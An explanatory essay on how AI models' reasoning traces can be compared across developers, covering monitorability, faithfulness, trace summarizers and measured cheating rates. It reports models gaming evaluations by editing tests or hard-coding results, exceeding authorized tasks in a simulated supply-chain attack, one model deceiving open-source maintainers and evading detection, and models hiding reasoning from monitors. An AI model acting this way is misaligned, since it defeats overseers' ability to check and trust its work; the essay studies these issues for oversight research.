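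Being able to follow such instructions doesn't show that a model hides anything when nobody asks it to. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) even raises the possibility that this control is useful in some cases. But it affects how much a reader can infer when a trace doesn't mention something. If GPT-5.5 never mentions graders, it probably isn't leaving them out deliberately, since it could hardly avoid a word even when told to. If Astra never mentioned them, deliberate omission would be harder to rule out.

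### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

A model does some of its work without writing anything. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through many layers of calculation. It can solve an easy problem entirely within those layers, much as a person can answer 7 × 8 without paper. It needs a written trace only when the problem is too long for that, so a model that can do more within its layers has to write less.

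GPT-6 Astra can do much more reasoning without writing it down than earlier models could. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports recent results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only six-minute problems. When AISI first tested Astra, it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. Outsiders can't easily check because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

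Astra also writes shorter traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* identifies this as the main reason its traces reveal less under ordinary conditions. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not intend this.

The model's design may also affect how much of its thinking it reveals. The disputed reports about Astra concern recurrent depth, which sends the same text through some of the model's layers more than once before it produces the next token. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked the technique to Astra revealing less of its thinking, but OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that the longest chain of calculations behind each token in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests a modest change.

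Looping doesn't necessarily shorten traces, either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two open Ouro models, each with different numbers of loops. On most of the eight tasks, the models wrote about as many tokens with more loops as with fewer. This is limited evidence about Astra because both are small research models, but it gives some reason to look for other causes of Astra's short traces.

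Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without a written trace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some design changes also let models do more without a written trace, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its trace. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence on perplexity and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without a written trace.

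Suppose two developers use the same reward design, but one has a better pretrained model. That model solves more of each problem without writing out its reasoning, so its traces are shorter and contain fewer remarks about graders. Someone cataloguing quirks from both developers' raw traces would see a real difference in the text, but might attribute it to reward design rather than pretraining.

### Visible, faithful and useful to a monitor

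*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that people often treat as one. A trace is visible if an observer can get it. It is faithful if its content reflects the internal calculation that produced the answer. A behavior is monitorable if a particular monitor, given the trace or the answer, detects it more accurately than a simple baseline does. Publishing raw traces makes them visible, but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful or that a behavior is monitorable.

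Two experiments on open-weight models show that a trace can have one of these properties without the other. In one, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. That is some evidence that the written step reflected real calculation. Yet a panel of three AI judges, which had the code, the trace and the correct answer, graded the model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

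The judges were too easily persuaded. In one trace, the model argued that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program write past the end of its memory. The judges accepted this, but a human expert rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen that way.

In the other experiment, the question included a false claim that an expert favored a wrong answer. An AI monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 cases. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the trace added nothing to the monitor's accuracy. Most traces mentioned the expert, and seven attempts to find a specific place in the model where the claim took effect all failed. The monitor's success therefore does not show whether the traces were faithful.

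Li and colleagues want researchers to state which property they are claiming, what text they examined, and which steps in the argument they tested or merely assumed. This would separate claims about quirks that look alike. Researchers need only visible raw traces to show that one model writes "marinade" more often than another. To claim that it thinks about graders more often, they must also assume that both models' traces are about equally faithful on that subject, which nobody has shown for any two developers. Google's misapplied penalty shows why that assumption is risky, since its model mentioned shortcuts less often while apparently taking more of them.

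More text can even make a monitor worse. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI has not explained why or disclosed how many records the test included, and other studies have found cases where the trace helped. One possible explanation is that models from the same family make similar errors of judgment, so the monitor accepts flawed justifications in the trace.

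For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process its models' full traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. If every developer released raw traces on the same condition, researchers would have all the text but would have to process each developer's traces with that developer's own models.

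## Which comparisons can be made fairly now?

Researchers can already compare how often different developers' agents cheat, because cheating leaves evidence outside the reasoning trace. They can also compare the wording of raw traces from open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' raw traces, so researchers depend on estimates or on evaluators with special access. No evaluator seems to have published a comparison of wording across those three companies.

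| Design | What it holds equal | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only answers and actions | Type of access, for every developer | Quirks that appear only in the trace |
| Compare raw traces from open-weight models | Type of access | Quirks of closed models, unless an open-weight one resembles them |
| Summarize open-weight traces | The trace, so that only the summary can change the count | Ways in which commercial summarizers differ from the researcher's |
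| Show one model's reasoning in two ways | The model | Differences between developers |
| Give one evaluator everyone's raw traces | Type of access, tasks and graders | Quirks that the evaluator's tests do not bring out |

### Answers and actions

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios where they could. The rates below are from Gray Swan's tracker, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

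| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, while the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic differ by 3.3 points. An average of the two Google models would not represent either one well. The older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is from Google's faster and cheaper line, so age, size or a change in training could each explain the gap.

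With only 25 scenarios, small differences are also hard to interpret. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Claude's 4.1% could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario, or from occasional cheating in many. Google's gap is too large to come from one scenario, since producing it would take at least 14.

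The ranking also depends on the kind of misbehavior. Gray Swan separately tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings. Being customers evidently didn't protect Google or xAI from bad scores, but Kolter's board seat is a reason for someone else to repeat the test that OpenAI's models won.

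Other tests suggest that cheating rates depend heavily on how a scenario is worded. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* used four scenarios to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and small changes to the prompt had a large effect. The UK's AISI also found that wording mattered when it tested whether agents would go beyond their authorized task and carry out a simulated supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use). Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate fell substantially when AISI told it that anything not listed was off limits, so the test partly measured how Astra interprets an ambiguous instruction.

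These three OpenAI models also differ more from one another than many developers do. On the older *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (separate from Gray Swan's), 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

Equal access doesn't guarantee that a grader is equally accurate for every model, but researchers can check this because they have all the evidence. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by hard-coding the expected results or editing the tests. It compared three ways of detecting cheating (hidden extra tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files) with human review. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the accuracy of a summary of Astra's reasoning in this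 way.

Researchers can't tell from actions alone why a model cheated or whether it hesitated first. If two agents both edit a test file, one may have been thinking about the grader and the other may have misread the task.

### Raw traces from open-weight models

Several studies have compared raw traces across developers using only open-weight models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models from eight families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4. Each model received the same three system prompts, which are instructions placed before a user's message. *Lie to Me*, the study of misleading hints, tested 12 models chosen to cover a wide range of sizes and training methods. Google and OpenAI can therefore be represented in such comparisons, at least by their open-weight models, but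 neither study includes a Claude model.

Both studies remove the summarizer as a source of false differences, but other sources remain. One is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In the 15-model study, gpt-oss ran at low, medium and high effort, while DeepSeek V4 ran at high and "max". Except in a separate analysis of effort, each model's rate combines traces from all of its settings. Suppose both models made an odd remark in 10% of traces at low effort, 20% at medium, 30% at high and 40% at max. With equal numbers of traces at each setting, gpt-oss would have a rate of 20% and DeepSeek V4 a rate of 35%, even though they behave identically at any given setting.

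A scoring program can also treat reasoning as part of the answer if it doesn't recognize the model's output format. gpt-oss marks its reasoning differently from most open-weight models, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring error that resulted. The researchers had told gpt-oss-20b not to reason and assumed that it wouldn't, but it wrote reasoning in all 1,000 cases, and their program scored the reasoning and the answer as one text. A cataloguer who made the same mistake could record quirks of the reasoning as quirks of the answer.

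Trace length can also produce a false difference, and *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) controls for it well. The researchers searched the traces of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ on 8,262 problems for passages that read like a conversation. They compared each model with a conventional relative, to keep the developer and underlying pretrained model the same. They also adjusted for the logarithm of trace length, which treats a doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens like one from 10,000 to 20,000. The reasoning models still had more conversational passages.

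A clear difference between developers' traces may have a cause other than reward design. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models of all sizes reason alike and repeatedly go back over their work, while DeepSeek-R1-7B works straight through a problem. Four habits, such as looking for unusual inputs and comparing alternative solutions, each appeared in 15% to 46% of the DeepSeek model's traces and in more than 80% of those from Qwen3 and QwQ. The researchers suspect that the models learned their styles from different example traces.

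That explanation is plausible because DeepSeek-R1-7B is a Qwen model that Alibaba pretrained and DeepSeek then trained on R1's examples. Its "DeepSeek" style was added to a model that another company had pretrained, so developer names are a poor guide to training history here.

The same training can also affect two developers' models differently. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, researchers used the same recipe and examples to train gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model to reason in a language with little training text. When they told each model to reason in English, gpt-oss did so 95% of the time and Qwen never did. The gap was smaller in the versions they released, at 62.5% and 44.8%. They could not explain the difference. A difference in habits between two developers' models is therefore weak evidence that the models were trained with different rewards.

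A large coding scheme makes comparisons more consistent, but it captures only what is on its list. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, labeled 192,000 traces from 18 models with 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. None of these elements would capture an out-of-place word, such as "marinade" in a chemistry problem. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to count. Of the 1,598 papers on language model reasoning that Li, Kargupta and colleagues reviewed, 46% examined step-by-step organization and only 9% examined working backward from a goal.

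### How well does gpt-oss represent OpenAI?

gpt-oss can show what one OpenAI reasoning model's raw traces look like, and *Learning to Reason* (2025) used it this way, comparing its reasoning style with DeepSeek-R1's. The two sets of traces differ considerably in style and length. Whether the difference extends to OpenAI's closed models is much less certain.

The argument for using gpt-oss as a stand-in rests mostly on its ability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model comes close to o4-mini on programming and tool-use tests. But equally capable models can have different quirks. Even o3's habits changed a great deal during its safety training.

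Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models of the time both scored low in the March 2026 study of how well models control their traces. On that one property, gpt-oss would have been a reasonable stand-in for those closed models, but it is not one for GPT-6 Astra, which has far more control over its traces.

Trace length has probably diverged too. gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME mathematics competition problem. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning text from several closed models and found that they differ mainly in how much reasoning they write out. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was the shortest and most direct.

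Researchers could test gpt-oss as a stand-in by using quirks already counted in OpenAI's raw traces. They could give it science questions like those in the o3 study and count how often it writes "overshadow", or measure its share of non-Latin script, which was 0.016% for GPT-5. A match would justify using gpt-oss for that quirk and that generation of models, but it wouldn't show that gpt-oss shares o3's tendency to speculate about who is grading it.

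### Measuring what a summarizer removes

Researchers can't see which quirks OpenAI's summarizer deletes from OpenAI's traces, but they can see what a similar summarizer deletes from DeepSeek's. The procedure would be:

1. Collect raw traces from several open-weight models on the tasks of interest.
2. Have readers mark every trace that contains the quirk.
3. Summarize the traces with a language model, one stretch at a time, as commercial summarizers probably do.
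4. Have different readers, who have not seen the raw traces, look for the quirk in the summaries.
5. Work out the sensitivity and specificity of the summaries for that quirk.
6. Use both numbers to correct the rate observed in a closed developer's summaries.

gpt-oss would be convenient for the third step, because OpenAI designed its output format so that software can return a summary and the raw trace together. Nobody seems to have published the results of such an exercise for quirks.

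The main weakness is that the commercial summarizers aren't public. Researchers would have to guess the instructions, so they should try several versions and report the range of results.

The range of corrected rates could be wide. Suppose readers find mixed languages in 6% of a closed model's summaries, and the specificity is 0.99. In tests on open-weight traces, three imitation summarizers have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The corrected rates are then 56%, 17% and 10%. These estimates would show that the true rate is above 6%, but not whether mixed languages are an occasional slip or the model's normal way of working.

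Researchers could narrow the range by checking their imitation summarizers against real summaries. Panfilov and colleagues had 33 closed-model traces paired with the developers' own summaries, and an imitation is poor if it turns those traces into very different summaries. But 33 pairs from two models, all on mathematics, wouldn't be enough to validate an imitation for programming or for Gemini.

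Some quirks may not occur in any open-weight model. If none uses "illusions" and "overshadow" as o3 does, researchers could insert the words into ordinary reasoning traces and check whether they remain after summarization. A summarizer may remove inserted words more easily than words the model uses to express a thought, such as "watchers", so this test could underestimate how often the quirk would remain.

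Commercial summarizers can also refuse to summarize a model's reasoning, as one apparently did in July 2026. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos attacked a real open-source project, set up fake accounts and tried to persuade the maintainer to accept malicious code. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a message beginning "I can't help with this line of thinking" replaced part of the record of the model's reasoning. It then listed the problems, including deceiving maintainers and evading detection.

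When a summarizer refuses like this, readers lose the exact words of the most important traces but learn that something was wrong with them. Readers who count the refusal as evidence of a harmful plan will detect a larger share of such plans than readers who treat it as missing text. An imitation summarizer that never refuses would not reproduce either result.

### One model, two displays

A direct way to measure a commercial summarizer's effect is to compare the same model's visible reasoning before and after the developer starts summarizing it. Google's AI Studio switched from Gemini's raw traces to summaries in May 2025. If the model and users' tasks stayed the same, any sudden drop in how often a quirk appears would come from the summarizer.

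Google says in a message in *Massive Regression* that the summary is produced after the reasoning and does not affect performance, and that the model "still reasons with full thoughts for all queries". So the display change itself probably did not alter the reasoning.

That doesn't establish that AI Studio was serving the same version of Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. In the same message, Google acknowledges many complaints that a version called 05-06 had become worse at certain tasks. The name suggests a release on May 6, about two weeks before the display changed. Google doesn't specify which version AI Studio used before or after that change.

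Someone who compared raw traces saved in April with summaries from June could therefore be comparing two versions of Gemini as well as two displays. A fair test would need raw traces and summaries from the 05-06 version, on the same prompts. The only usable raw traces would be those that people happened to save during those two weeks, and people are more likely to save strange traces than dull ones. A complete log of prompts would help reduce this bias, because researchers could use every prompt instead of only the ones that produced something memorable.

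Developers can do this properly now, since they have the raw trace and the summary of every response. Anthropic could take 1,000 Claude traces, have people look for quirks in both the traces and their summaries, and publish the sensitivity for each quirk without releasing any text. Rare quirks would need a larger sample. If only 40 of the traces contained a quirk and 12 of their summaries showed it, the sensitivity would be 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.45.

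### One evaluator with everyone's raw traces

AISI has come closest to applying one protocol to several developers' raw traces. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), models had to hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, while following rules about what they could attack. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged any rule violations. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had found.

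Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a lot. People want to draw this kind of inference from a catalogue of quirks, and here the models faced the same tasks and the same monitor. But AISI didn't vary the training of any model, so this is still an argument by elimination.

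AISI's study quotes raw reasoning from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that outsiders can obtain raw traces from rival companies and examine them together. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cases where Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it, while Mythos recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. These are selected quotations, so they don't show that either habit is typical of its developer's models.

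However, AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. The monitor may also have had less text to check for cheating by those two models, which could have lowered their measured cheating rates. AISI describes all its rates as lower bounds.

Claude Opus 4.7 determines how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning before the action that counted as cheating. Even an evaluator who had everything the model wrote could therefore find almost nothing about cheating. The evaluator should record these cases as missing reasoning, separately from cases where the model reasoned at length and never mentioned the rules.

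In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The tests followed two protocols, each designed by a company with a stake in the result. AISI has since begun tracking a fixed set of properties across new models before their release. Taylor and colleagues report that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, but these properties concern oversight rather than odd vocabulary.

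The missing study of wording quirks would be fairly simple. Apollo Research has already measured the share of non-Latin script in the raw traces of three OpenAI models. An evaluator with access to Claude's and Gemini's raw traces could run the same count on the same tasks and list each model's most overused words. A program could do most of the work and output only totals, so developers would not have to let anyone publish a trace.

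### What a catalogue entry should record

Existing collections of AI misbehavior are useful for showing that a behavior can happen, but less useful for comparing developers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on three sources, including METR's own tests, which contributed 18 incidents but not every cheating attempt that METR found. Readers could count the incidents for each developer but couldn't calculate rates, because the total number of runs is missing. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures on cheating reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. People confirmed each reported case, but the tool may have missed others, and different tests covered different models.

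A model catalogue entry can prevent most of these misunderstandings by recording how someone looked for the quirk. The middle column below uses Panfilov and colleagues' result for Claude Opus 4.8, and the right-hand column is invented.

| Field | Recorded case | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk | States the answer before working it out | Puts a Chinese word in an English trace |
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer B's model 2.1, at high effort |
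| Type of access | Raw trace, recovered by outsiders | Summary |
| Traces read | 18, each on a different AIME problem | 1,000, all on programming tasks |
| Who read them | AI models, then the researchers | Two people who did not know the developer |
| Observed rate | 9 of 18 (50%) | 0 of 1,000 |
| Plausible true rate | 29% to 71% | 0% to 6% |

The range for Claude is a 95% confidence interval. It accounts for chance variation but not for differences between tasks, so it doesn't apply to how often Claude guesses first when writing a program.

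For developer B, the upper limit comes from the rule of three, adjusted for how often summaries preserve the quirk. If they preserve it in half of the traces that have it, the limit is 0.6%, and if they preserve it in one in 20, the limit is 6%. The entry gives the higher figure because nobody knows which is right.
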